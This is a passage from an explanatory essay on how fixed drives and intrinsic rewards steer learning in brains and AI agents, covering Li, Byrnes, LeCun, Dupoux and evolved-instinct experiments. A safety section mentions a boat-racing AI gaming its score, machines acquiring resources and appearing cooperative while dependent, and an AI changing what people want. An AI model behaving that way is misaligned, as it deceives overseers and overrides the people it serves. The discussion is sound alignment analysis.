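3. A fixed formula turns this series of errors into a score, and the agent subtracts the score for doing nothing from the same starting point.
4. A second network learns to predict the result, and the policy learns from that network's estimates.

If $n_k$ is the size of the prediction error $k$ steps after the action, the formula is

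$$C = 1.35\,(n_1 - n_K) \;-\; \frac{0.38}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K} n_k \;-\; 0.75\,\max(0,\; n_K - n_1)$$

The first term rewards errors that shrink, the second penalises errors that persist, and the third adds a penalty if they end up larger than they began. With $K = 3$:

| Errors after the action | Score |
|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 3.48 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | −0.76 |
| 1, 2, 4 | −7.44 |

The first two rows show a weakness in Li's formula. An action that causes a large surprise and then lets it fade scores better than one that causes no surprise. A drive-reduction reward avoids this because the penalty for getting hungrier cancels the reward for eating later, whereas Li's formula covers only what happens after the disturbance. The disturbing action's advantage should shrink as the world model learns to predict the disturbance.

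Li tested the agent on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the score counts the steps it lasts. In Taxi, it collects and delivers a passenger on a grid and loses points for wasted moves. None of the agents saw these scores during training. The averages over 30 runs were:

| What the agent learned from | CartPole | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Li's formula | 243.2 | 7.2 |
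| Prediction error | 80.8 | −1,263 |
| Random network distillation | 62.0 | −1,283 |
| A reward of zero throughout | 9.3 | −772 |

The agent with the formula delivered the passenger in 99.9 per cent of trials. It reached the threshold for solving CartPole only 55 per cent of the time, and its results there varied a lot between runs.

In a simpler task that Li designed, taking medicine raised pain equally in two situations, but it helped the agent in one and poisoned it in the other. A small pattern of pixels distinguished the two. The agent learned to value the medicine at 0.87 when it helped and −1.61 when it poisoned. It also learned to avoid an anaesthetic that lowered pain but had bad consequences. It chose the best action 97.9 per cent of the time. An agent that received the formula's true values directly scored 100 per cent, so this figure mostly measures how well the agent learned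 the formula's preferences. CartPole and Taxi are better evidence because their scores don't depend on the formula.

Li also checked whether the exact coefficients matter. Three other sets that still favoured recovery gave the same best action as the original in 92 to 94 per cent of cases, so the coefficients did not need fine tuning. When Li reversed the signs, agreement fell to zero. That was almost guaranteed, since reversing every score turns the best action into the worst. It confirms that the signs determine the agent's choices, but not that they are right for any task.

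By the three conditions, this agent learns from a reward. The formula produces a number that rates outcomes, and the policy learns to increase the agent's estimate of that number. Li agrees, describing the claim as "absence of environment reward, not absence of internal evaluation".

It is harder to judge how much of each task the formula already contains. The formula doesn't mention poles or passengers, and Li kept the coefficients the same throughout. But a falling pole probably produces growing prediction errors, and if so, "recovery is good and growth is bad" is close to an instruction to keep the pole up. Delivering a passenger has no such obvious link to recovery, so the Taxi result is more surprising, though other parts of the set-up may have helped. The agent could use facts decoded from the observations, and someone had to choose how to decode them. The environment also returned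 a flag at the end of each episode. In Taxi, this flag normally comes with a successful delivery, so it would be close to a label if the agent learned from it.

Li could distinguish between these explanations by removing the flag and the decoding, and by giving the same agent a task that requires it to leave things unsettled, such as knocking the pole over as quickly as possible. If the formula mainly favors recovery, the agent should do badly at that task no matter how long it trains.

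## How can a few fixed signals steer a large learned model?

Li's formula uses only the size and timing of prediction errors, so it works the same way whatever the agent's world model has learned. But most human motives depend on what a person is thinking about, such as wanting a friend to be well or hating to look foolish in front of a colleague. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sweetness, or to a dark shape that grows quickly overhead, but they can't build one for "friend" or "colleague" because a person has to learn those concepts first.

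A designer who wanted the robot in the flat to enjoy its owner's company would have the same difficulty. After some training, part of the robot's network will become active whenever the owner is near, but the random starting values determine which part. It might be unit 4,127 in one robot and a pattern across 300 units in another, so the designer can't connect a reward to the right part in advance. A further learning process could look for the right units, but it would need a signal that indicated when it had found them. An essay in Asterisk treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how symbols get connected to things in the world.

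### Two subsystems, and predictors that connect them

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes that the brain has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of a human brain. He believes its connections start out random and its output is useless at first. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which send rewards and other teaching signals to the learning subsystem and can also trigger behaviour directly.

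The steering subsystem has its own crude senses. A mouse's visual cortex has to learn what birds look like, but the superior colliculus, a simple visual area in the brainstem, responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the view. In nature such a blob is often a bird diving at the mouse, and a fixed link makes the mouse run. Genes can build this link because both ends are in predictable places. Such detectors make mistakes, as Conspec does with faces. A human spider detector would probably respond to a centipede and miss a spider that kept still.

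Many small predictors connect the two parts. Each one learns to predict a single signal from the steering subsystem, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or alarm, from whatever is active in the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and amygdala. He doesn't commit himself to a formula, but a simple one that would work is

$$\hat s = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \mu\, c_i\,(s - \hat s)$$

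Here $c_i$ is the activity of learned pattern $i$, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection, $s$ is the signal that arrives and $\hat s$ is the prediction of it. The genes only have to specify where $s$ comes from and where $\hat s$ goes. Learning then finds the patterns that predict $s$, wherever they are.

### From a spider to a fear of the basement

Suppose someone is standing in a basement, daydreaming about a singer, when a spider runs across the floor:

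1. The superior colliculus detects the scuttling movement, and the steering subsystem triggers alarm.
2. The same reaction turns the person's eyes and attention to the spider, which interrupts the daydream.
3. The cortex now represents a spider in a basement, and the alarm predictor strengthens its connections from those patterns.
4. Later, the predictor can set off the alarm by itself when similar patterns become active.

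Without the second step, the person might learn to feel alarm at the thought of the singer. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem prevents this by controlling attention and the learning rate, so that this kind of predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they can see.

The predictor also has to learn that the spider matters and the basement doesn't. With a learning rate of 0.5 and both connections starting at zero, four visits to the basement would change them like this:

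| Visit | Alarm signal | Prediction beforehand | "Spider" connection afterwards | "Basement" connection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider present | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No spider | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spider present | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| No spider | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

If a friend says there is a spider behind the sofa, the concept becomes active and the predictor gives 0.63, although no spider is in view. The steering subsystem can accept this prediction and raise the alarm. It does the same when the person just thinks about reaching behind the sofa, so that plan feels bad and the person drops it. The crude detector responded only to scuttling movement, but the person now has a motive that depends on language and memory.

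The steering subsystem can also overrule a prediction. In one experiment, rats learned to dread a lever that signalled an intensely salty liquid. When researchers later deprived them of salt, the rats approached the lever at once, before tasting the liquid again. A single learned estimate of how good or bad the lever was would have kept them away. Byrnes proposes that a separate predictor predicted salt, and the steering subsystem combined this prediction with the body's lack of salt. His theory therefore needs many predictors, because an overall score doesn't record that salt is what makes the lever bad.

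### How a person comes to care about someone else

The 2026 paper uses the same parts to explain compassion. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". A predictor learns when this signal tends to come on, so that later just thinking of an acquaintance can activate it.

The steering subsystem also needs a signal for how Zoe feels. Another predictor has already learned, from the person's own experience, to link the cortex's representation of pleasure or displeasure to the actual feeling. Byrnes suggests that when the person notices Zoe, the steering subsystem briefly shifts attention away from the person's own bodily sensations. The cortex's representation of feelings then settles on whatever fits the current thought about Zoe. If she looks upset, the predictor signals displeasure, and because the other-person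 signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the displeasure as hers, all within a fraction of a second.

Two further quantities determine the reaction. One is whether the steering subsystem has Zoe down as a friend or an enemy, and the other is how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes describes a circuit and gives no equation, but its simplest form would be

$$r = a \, f \, p$$

where $p$ is Zoe's apparent pleasure or displeasure, $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ is the person's momentary arousal. If Zoe is a friendly neighbour in distress, with $p = -0.8$, $f = 0.5$ and $a = 0.25$, the reward is −0.1. If she is a friendly boss and $a$ is 1, it is −0.4. If she is an enemy and $f$ is −0.5, it becomes +0.4, and her distress is enjoyable. The same circuit therefore produces both compassion and spite.

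It may also explain why people want to be liked. The detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact or says "hey", and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. The circuit therefore rewards you most often when the other person is pleased with you, and the predictors learn to steer you toward that. Someone who hardly notices people in the background but reacts strongly to eye contact would develop more desire for approval than compassion.

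Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors but less confident about how people read each other's feelings, and he calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where in the brain several of the signals are. Some support comes from a study in which rats freed a trapped companion only if they felt friendly towards it. But Byrnes concedes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that something simpler could explain why rats help each other, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat.

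A more general weakness is that learned concepts can change after a predictor has learned to rely on them. Byrnes has sketched how imprinting in geese might work, with a crude detector training a "mother" predictor between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, after which the predictor permanently stops learning. A reader objected that the rest of the gosling's brain keeps learning, so the patterns that once represented its mother may come to represent something else. Byrnes accepted that this could happen and was sceptical of the direct remedy of having the predictor retrain itself on its own most confident answers. It might keep track of the mother, or it might drift until it responded to noise.

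### Evidence from brain cells

The main anatomical evidence for the split comes from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify nerve cells by their active genes. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that cell types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, where most small regions have types of their own. Researchers had expected the cortex to be especially varied, with one estimate of as many as 1,000 cell types, but different areas within the cortex mostly repeat the same types, as do areas within the striatum and within the cerebellum.

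They describe the relation between the number of cells $N$ and the number of types $T$ as a power law:

$$T = kN^b$$

The exponent $b$ is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. If $b$ were 0.2, for example, ten times as many cells would come with about 1.6 times as many types, compared with about 16 times as many if $b$ were 1.2. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learning system grows by adding copies of the same unit, much as engineers add parameters to a neural network. Innate behaviours need special-purpose circuits. Swallowing, for instance, coordinates dozens of muscles and must fit in with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway.

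The swallowing example also shows a limit of this evidence. A brainstem that only kept the body running would need many cell types too, so variety alone doesn't show that these regions teach the cortex anything. Experiments that stimulate particular cells provide stronger evidence. In rodents, stimulating different groups of cells in the steering regions can produce thirst, itch, nausea or something like loneliness, which at least connects these cells to motives.

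Other animals provide evidence for specialised teaching signals. The Asterisk essay describes about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in fruit flies, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older bird's song. The young bird has to remember that song to make the comparison, so the signal depends on something it has learned. This signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate, presumably because it is performing rather than practising.

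The claim that the learning subsystem starts from random connections is more doubtful. Cells of the same type can be wired in different ways, so a uniform set of cell types doesn't rule out innate knowledge in the connections. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that no natural organism starts with a randomly initialised network. Learning from scratch also doesn't easily explain the chicks that kept believing that hidden objects still exist despite contrary experience, unless they learned this in the egg. But Byrnes's predictors would still be useful if the cortex started with some structure, because they are needed wherever genes can't specify in advance which cells will represent a concept.

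The cell-type paper also isn't independent support for Byrnes's theory. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the subsystem idea and thank him for help with the writing. Their interpretation of the atlases depends on Byrnes's theory, though the atlases themselves, one of which Chen helped produce, do not.

### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Engineers have proposed similar divisions for machines. The position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent whose behaviour comes from "intrinsic objectives" rather than external supervision. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes actions, and a world model predicts their results. A cost module then computes a single number, the agent's expected discomfort.

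The cost has two parts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the intrinsic cost as hard-wired and unchangeable. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the breaking of a built-in rule. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. The agent looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total:

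$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big[\mathrm{IC}(s_t) + \mathrm{TC}(s_t)\big], \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

$\mathrm{IC}$ is the intrinsic cost, $\mathrm{TC}$ is the trainable critic and $\mathrm{Pred}$ is the world model. Suppose the robot in the flat plans three moves ahead. Going under the sofa has no intrinsic cost during those moves, but the robot has been stuck there before, so the critic adds 6 at the end. Going round the sofa uses energy, which has an intrinsic cost of 1 per move, and the critic adds nothing. The totals are 6 and 3, so the robot goes round. The critic lets the robot account for trouble that would come after the moves it has planned.

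*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) distinguishes this design from reinforcement learning because the agent can work out future costs without acting. Every module is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a slight change in an action would change the total cost, and improve the plan before the robot moves. In slides for an April talk, LeCun (2022) adds that a faster policy can learn by copying the actions in finished plans. By the three conditions for a reward, though, the intrinsic cost is a reward with its sign reversed, since it is a number inside the agent that rates outcomes and the agent tries to reduce it.

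The design leaves open how a fixed intrinsic cost can respond to learned concepts. If the cost takes only raw sensor data as input, it can detect a collision or a low battery, but hardly whether a person is upset. In LeCun's slides, its input is the estimated state $s$, which contains much more. But perception is learned, which raises the same problem as in the gosling. Byrnes has asked how a fixed module can keep interpreting a state description that changes.

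### A controller that decides how to learn

In March 2026, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik asked who decides when a machine learns and from what. Engineers currently decide both. They choose the data, train a language model to predict text, and then train it again with reinforcement learning. A toddler with a new toy may watch another child use it, try it out or ask for help, and switches between these without being told to.

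Their proposal has three parts. Two of them are System A, which learns from observation by prediction, and System B, which learns from action by trial and error. System A gives System B a compact description of the world and a prediction error that can serve as a curiosity reward, while System B moves the eyes and body so that System A gets better data. Imitation needs both systems, because a child copying a wave has to learn what waving looks like from outside, and then try out movements to find which commands produce the same result with a smaller arm.

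System M, the controller, never handles images or motor commands itself. It reads a few summary signals and opens or closes the connections between System A, System B and a memory of past events. Dupoux and colleagues divide its inputs into three kinds. Epistemic signals report how learning is going, for example through prediction error or uncertainty. Species-specific signals come from innate detectors for such things as a direct gaze or a looming object. Bodily signals, which they call somatic, include energy and pain. For the robot in the flat, a few of the controller's rules might be:

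| Signal | Kind | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| The world model keeps failing to predict a new toy | Epistemic | Has System B push the toy and System A learn from the result |
| A face is looking straight at the robot | Species-specific | Stops System B from acting and has System A watch the person |
| The battery is low | Bodily | Stops exploration and follows a known route to the dock |
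| The robot is charging | Bodily | Disconnects the camera and replays memories for both systems to learn from |

The last rule imitates sleep, when the brain largely shuts out the senses and replays recent events. In response to pain, the controller would both switch modes and raise the learning rate, because pain in animals interrupts the current plan and can produce learning from a single event.

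Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M stays fixed throughout the agent's life. They argue that fixed rules can still allow people to learn how to learn, at school for instance, if one of the rules is to pay attention to teachers. When a teacher points at something or looks directly at a child, the controller can send the teacher's words to be learned, and what the child then learns can be as elaborate as a recipe or a ritual.

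An outer loop sets the starting point. A list of parameters $\phi$, which plays the part of a genome, specifies all three systems at "birth":

$$(A_0, B_0, M) = \mathrm{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \mathrm{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \mathrm{Env})$$

$\mathrm{Env}$ is the environment. Systems A and B change during the agent's life, while M stays fixed. After each life, a fitness function scores it and the search adjusts $\phi$. People would write only the fitness function and the environments. The agent gets no outside score while it learns, but a score written by people still determines which instincts it is born with.

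Dupoux and colleagues have not built the system they propose, and they call System M a conceptual sketch. One obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the outer loop gets only one data point from each simulated lifetime. A million lives of a million steps each would take $10^{12}$ steps, and the simulated world would have to be both realistic and fast. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are "probably decades away", though they offer no calculation for this.

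The controller partly avoids the problem of learned concepts. A prediction error is a number that means the same thing for a toy as for a sentence, so fixed rules can use it without access to what the agent has learned. But the paper also lists dominant, prestigious and in-group individuals among the species-specific signals. A simple detector might recognise a threatening posture, but it could hardly recognise prestige, which depends on what others in the group think. To detect prestige, System M would need something like Byrnes's predictors.

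### Many specific drives or a few general ones?

Byrnes expects the human steering subsystem to contain a long list of drives, while Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and the brain, argues for a short one. Cannell thinks that an infant's brain learns mainly from prediction, the value of information and a drive for empowerment, or keeping many options open, and that most other motives then develop by themselves. For example, children seek status because they discover that what their parents think greatly affects what they can do. Cannell makes exceptions for sex and some of the instincts behind altruism.

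One of Byrnes's two main objections is that infants can't work out what will give them more options later, and adults often can't either. A man with a quick temper may gain influence because people are afraid to cross him, but he doesn't lose his temper for that reason. Cannell replies that they don't need to work this out, because a baby learns to control its limbs through a general mechanism for gaining control over whatever matters, and the same mechanism later leads the child to seek control over what other people believe.

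The other objection is that some lessons are too dangerous to learn by trial and error. An animal in the wrong habitat may notice nothing wrong until it freezes or a predator catches it. Byrnes therefore expects evolution to have made good habitats pleasant to look at, and he thinks this may be why people in many countries like pictures of open land with water and trees. The brain would only need to detect some visual pattern much simpler than a tree. An innate tree detector would be hard to specify with about 25,000 genes, and Byrnes doesn't claim that there is one. Cannell thinks such views appeal because they are informative. The two couldn't agree on whether a window with a river view still provides information after three years.

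Experiments partly support each side. In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, agents that sought empowerment stayed in places they already knew, so the drive works badly for the kind of beginner Cannell has in mind. Chicks prefer the movement of a walking hen before they could have learned that hens are useful. On the other side, simulated fish formed shoals with only curiosity and a limited time to learn, which shows that some behaviour that looks like the product of a special social drive can arise without one.

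Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than it first appears. Byrnes guessed that a full description of human drives would take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell found this reasonable. They also have much the same solution to the problem of learned concepts, in which simple innate detectors fire at the same time as the learned circuits for the same thing, and the brain uses the correlation to find those circuits.

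How many drives a machine needs also depends on what they are for. Byrnes thinks that general intelligence may need only a few, such as curiosity early in training and perhaps an innate interest in people or language, since a machine driven by curiosity alone might study the shapes of clouds forever. He puts compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness in a separate group. Some people who seem to lack them can still plan, do science and understand ethics, even though they don't care about it. A few drives may therefore be enough to make a machine capable without including the ones that would make it kind.

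### Why choosing the drives is a safety problem

On this view, a developer who wants a capable AI has a strong incentive to get the first group of drives right but much less incentive to add the second. Byrnes argues that the same learning algorithm could produce a thousand very different sets of goals if it were given a thousand different reward functions. The differences might not show at first, because nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire knowledge and resources and to get along with people while it depends on them.

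Writing down a good drive is also hard. A drive such as "do whatever my supervisor wants" depends on a learned concept, "what my supervisor wants", and Byrnes says that nobody knows how to build a drive that refers to it reliably. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he raises a similar objection to LeCun's design, which LeCun and others have presented as a route to AI that is controllable and even kind. Byrnes argues that the design could lead to such AI only if someone solves a hard technical problem about what goes into the intrinsic cost.

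A simple substitute for the real goal can fail once the learner becomes good at pursuing the substitute. Chen and Macosko compare people's taste for refined sugar with an AI that learned to score more in a boat-racing game by circling to collect bonuses than by finishing the race. They suggest that current AI may lack the large set of opposing drives that keeps animals in check. But adding drives doesn't automatically make an AI safer. If Byrnes is right about compassion, a machine with a faithful copy of the human circuit would also be capable of spite, so engineers would have to understand the circuit well enough to leave out the part that produces spite.

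Cannell proposes having the AI maximise the options open to humanity. People could then pursue whatever they valued, and no one would have to list those values for the AI. Byrnes objects that people give up options whenever they use them, as when someone spends savings on a wedding, so the AI would have a reason to stop them or change what they want. Cannell suggests rewarding the AI for the options people have at a fixed date, such as 2048, and leaving it indifferent to how they use them afterwards. Byrnes agrees that this would remove that problem. He still worries that such an AI might replace friendship with a system of contracts that coordinated people better, if it calculated that this would give them more options.

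Dupoux and colleagues see a related danger in their own blueprint. Animals act on internal signals that only roughly track reproductive success, and when the environment changes, these signals can lead to addiction or self-harm. An artificial agent with similar signals might go wrong in similar ways, and its freedom to explore would make it harder to control. The researchers suggest that people should be able to audit System M and intervene in it, which might be easier than inspecting the much larger networks it directs.

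How urgent this is depends on which kind of AI turns out to matter most. Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to learn continually from built-in drives, as brains do, and doubts that language models will become that powerful. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to him but acknowledges that his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if sufficiently advanced language models don't need such an architecture.

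## Where do useful instincts come from?

Engineers wrote nearly all the artificial drives described so far. Animals got theirs from evolution, and since about 1990 researchers have imitated this by simulating evolution as an outer loop around learning. Agents that do well over a whole life leave the most offspring. Each offspring inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's genome, a list of numbers that sets its instincts and often its starting connections, but it usually inherits nothing the parent learned.

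The outer loop selects agents for fitness, while each agent follows its drives. Suppose a manufacturer designs new robots by making small changes to copies of the old ones that stayed in use longest. A robot's fitness is its years of service, which it can't sense while it works. It acts on its battery rule and visit counter, drives that persist in later models only if they tend to keep robots in service.

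Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that an agent can't learn all its preferences. To learn that something is good, it needs an evaluation to learn from. If it learned that evaluation too, it needed an earlier one to do so, so at least one evaluation must be innate.

### An inherited evaluation network

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, let this innate evaluation evolve. Their agents lived in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two neural networks. The action network chose its moves and changed during its life. The evaluation network gave every situation a score, and its connections stayed as the agent had inherited them. The agent learned from the change in score between one step and the next:

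$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent senses and $E$ is the evaluation network's score. A positive $r_t$ makes the action network more likely to repeat its move in a similar situation, and a negative $r_t$ makes it less likely to.

In a recent reconstruction of this world, a plant three cells away produces a signal of 0.67, and a plant two cells away produces 0.83. An agent's evaluation network uses this signal to compute a score, which serves as an internal reward that nobody designed. If the network has a positive connection from the signal, each step towards a plant raises the score, and the agent learns to approach plants. An agent with a negative connection learns to avoid them and will probably starve before it has offspring.

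Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but they gave no statistical tests and left out many of their settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent. A trial ended when every agent had died, or after 2,000 steps:

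| Agents | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution alone | 837 |

Adding evolution to learning improved results by only about 6 per cent, and evolution without learning did worse than random movement. The time limit probably explains much of this, because useful mutations need many generations to spread. Some of the effects that Ackley and Littman described took more than 3 million steps to appear.

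The agents that only learned inherited nothing, so selection had not shaped their evaluation networks, yet they outlasted the agents that didn't learn. Part of the benefit of learning must come from something other than a good drive. The form of the policy also mattered. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations that only learned survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than the neural populations that both learned and evolved.

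Batali and Grundy point out that Ackley and Littman made a good drive fairly easy to evolve. The evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced.

### Networks that teach themselves

Besides critics such as evaluation networks, evolution can produce teachers, which supply answers to copy. In Nolfi and Parisi (1996), *Learning to Adapt to Changing Environments in Evolving Neural Networks*, a small wheeled robot had to explore a walled arena efficiently, and the arena changed from one generation to the next. Nolfi and Floreano (1999) describe the design in *Learning and Evolution*. The arena measured 60 by 20 cm and contained a target that the robot couldn't sense. The walls were either dark, which the robot's sensors detected from about 1 cm away, or bright, which they detected from 6 cm. A robot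 that always turned as soon as it detected a wall would explore the dark arena well but miss a wide strip around the edge of the bright one.

The robot's four sensor inputs fed two motor units, which drove the wheels, and two teaching units, which produced targets for the motor units. At each step, the same kind of error-correcting rule that could train Byrnes's predictors adjusted the motor connections to bring the motor units' outputs closer to their targets. The teaching connections never changed during a robot's life, but the targets differed between the two arenas because the sensor inputs did. Average sensor activity was 0.11 between dark walls and 0.24 between bright ones.

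Robots that learned in this way did worse at birth than robots that evolved without learning, but better once they had learned. They had inherited a predisposition to learn rather than a finished skill, and this predisposition depended on both halves of the network. A robot given random motor connections at birth explored badly all its life, while one given random teaching connections lost whatever ability it was born with as it learned. Robots that steered directly by the teaching units also did worse, so the targets were useful only as corrections to the particular motor connections that had evolved with them. The robots also inherited a way of moving that made the two arenas look more different to their sensors, which made it easier to learn the right behaviour for each.

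Self-teaching doesn't help when a fixed network can already sense everything it needs. In *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, Robinson and Bullinaria simulated agents in a world with a 600-day year. Food appeared only in summer, so an agent had to bury some to eat later. When agents could sense the season, their own energy and the nearest food, self-teaching gave no significant advantage over a fixed network.

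The researchers then removed every input except the position of the nearest food. An agent standing on food now always received the same input, so a fixed network always responded in the same way. Agents with fixed networks ate everything they found and starved soon after summer ended, at about 410 days. Self-teaching agents buried food at first and later switched to eating it, which kept them alive for about 450 days, but they could switch only once. When the genome set a separate learning rate for each connection, agents could switch back and forth, and many reached the experiment's limit of 5,000 days. The researchers couldn't fully explain how these agents switched, since different evolutionary runs produced different mechanisms.

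### Why the best drive is not fitness

Evolving a drive is one way to find a good one, but a direct search makes it easier to see why one drive works better than another. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defined the best reward function for an agent as the one that leads it to the highest fitness on average:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\big[F(h)\big]$$

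$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions to search, $E$ is an environment drawn at random from a range $P$, $h$ is the history of an agent's life as it learns from $r$ in that environment, and $F$ is the fitness of that life. The search trains untrained agents with each candidate reward function in many environments and keeps the function whose agents end up fittest.

One of their environments was a small grid with two boxes. An agent had to open a box before it could eat the food inside, and its fitness depended only on eating. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward functions in that version gave reward for opening boxes as well as for eating. Young agents therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and already had the skill when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating got no reward to learn from until then.

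A second environment, in Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had food and water in different places, and an agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Fitness counted only the time without hunger, but agents did better if their reward also favoured not being thirsty. With unlimited time, a learner rewarded only for eating could work out that it needed to drink first. Real learners have short lives, so a drive such as thirst, which rewards a useful intermediate step, can serve them better than a reward based on fitness alone.

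The same reasoning explains why Barto, Singh and Lewis doubt that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation are sharply distinct. Eating contributes to reproduction more directly than playing with boxes does, but the search can attach a reward to either because both contribute. Singh and colleagues also reject the idea that animals come to like exploring because it has led to food. A reward learned that way fades unless food keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without food, and children explore very soon after birth.

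Testing reward functions one by one is slow. Barto (2010) describes a method that calculates how a small change to the reward would affect the agent's fitness, then adjusts the reward to increase fitness. Starting from random rewards, the method found good ones in both the box world and the hunger-thirst world.

Evolved drives can also depart from fitness. Batali and Grundy used very simple worlds with 16 situations and gave their agents no direct signal of health or energy. In one world, each situation was a row of four bits, such as 0011, and each of four actions flipped one bit. A situation with two 1s added 1 to the agent's fitness, one with three or four 1s subtracted 1, and the others added nothing. Because every action flips a bit, an agent can't stay in a situation with two 1s, so the best it can do is alternate between situations with two 1s and situations with one. In some of these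 worlds, the agents evolved evaluations that tracked fitness fairly accurately but with systematic distortions. The distortions often improved behaviour, for instance by building a good strategy into the evaluation or by making important features of the world easier to learn.

An outer loop can also find an instinct that makes learning safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-Learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) evolved a fixed network that could modify the noisy, exploratory actions of a second network, which learned during the agent's life. The agent had to reach new targets on a flat map with forbidden zones, and it learned to do so without entering them. The second network still learned from an ordinary task reward, so the instinct replaced only the harmful experience an agent would otherwise need to learn to avoid the zones.

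### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can carry at most 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections among 86 billion nerve cells, and identifying the cell at the far end of a connection takes about 36 bits. A full wiring list would need about 600,000 times as many bits as the genome can carry. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this a genomic bottleneck and argues that genes must specify rules for wiring a brain rather than the wiring itself.

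Nolfi and Floreano describe a 1996 experiment by Floreano and Mondada in which a robot's genome specified how the connections in its network learned, but not how strong they were. The network had 27 connections, and the genome used six bits for each, or 162 in total. The six bits set whether the connection excited or inhibited its target, whether it drove the target or only adjusted its strength, and which of four learning rules and four learning rates it used. All the connection strengths began as small random values.

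The best robots learned to drive round a looping track in fewer than ten cycles of sensing and moving. One always began by backing up until it found an object, then turned until the object was on its right. This gave its learning rules input to act on. Its connections kept changing even after its behaviour had settled. Saving space matters little in a network this small, so the experiment shows that inherited rules can be enough for a simple skill, but not that they would be enough for a large brain.

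### How learning helps the outer loop

Learning can also make instincts easier to evolve. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that animals able to learn a useful behaviour would survive long enough for evolution to make it innate, even though animals don't inherit what their parents learned. Nolfi and Floreano explain this Baldwin effect with a model that Hinton and Nowlan published in 1987. In the model, a network has 20 possible connections and is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. Each gene can make a connection present, make it absent or leave it open, and an agent spends its life trying random settings for the open ones.

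Without learning, a random genome has about one chance in a million of being right, and a genome with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none. With learning, near misses start to count:

| Correct genes | Open genes | Average number of guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 5 | 32 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 |

An agent with fewer genes left open to learning finds the answer earlier and benefits from it for longer, so selection gradually replaces learning with instinct. The model simplifies a great deal, because an agent has to recognise the right answer when it finds it, and Batali and Grundy object that the experimenter did this for the agent.

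In *Evolving Self-supervised Neural Networks*, Le (2019) found a similar advantage in agents that had to judge for themselves. Twenty agents, each with a self-teaching network like Nolfi and Parisi's, searched a square world for food and avoided poison whose colours partly resembled the food's. The agents evolved for 100 generations. Each generation lasted 5,000 steps, after which the agents that had eaten more food were more likely to reproduce. Le compared them with agents that evolved but didn't learn, and with agents that taught themselves but started from new random networks in every generation.

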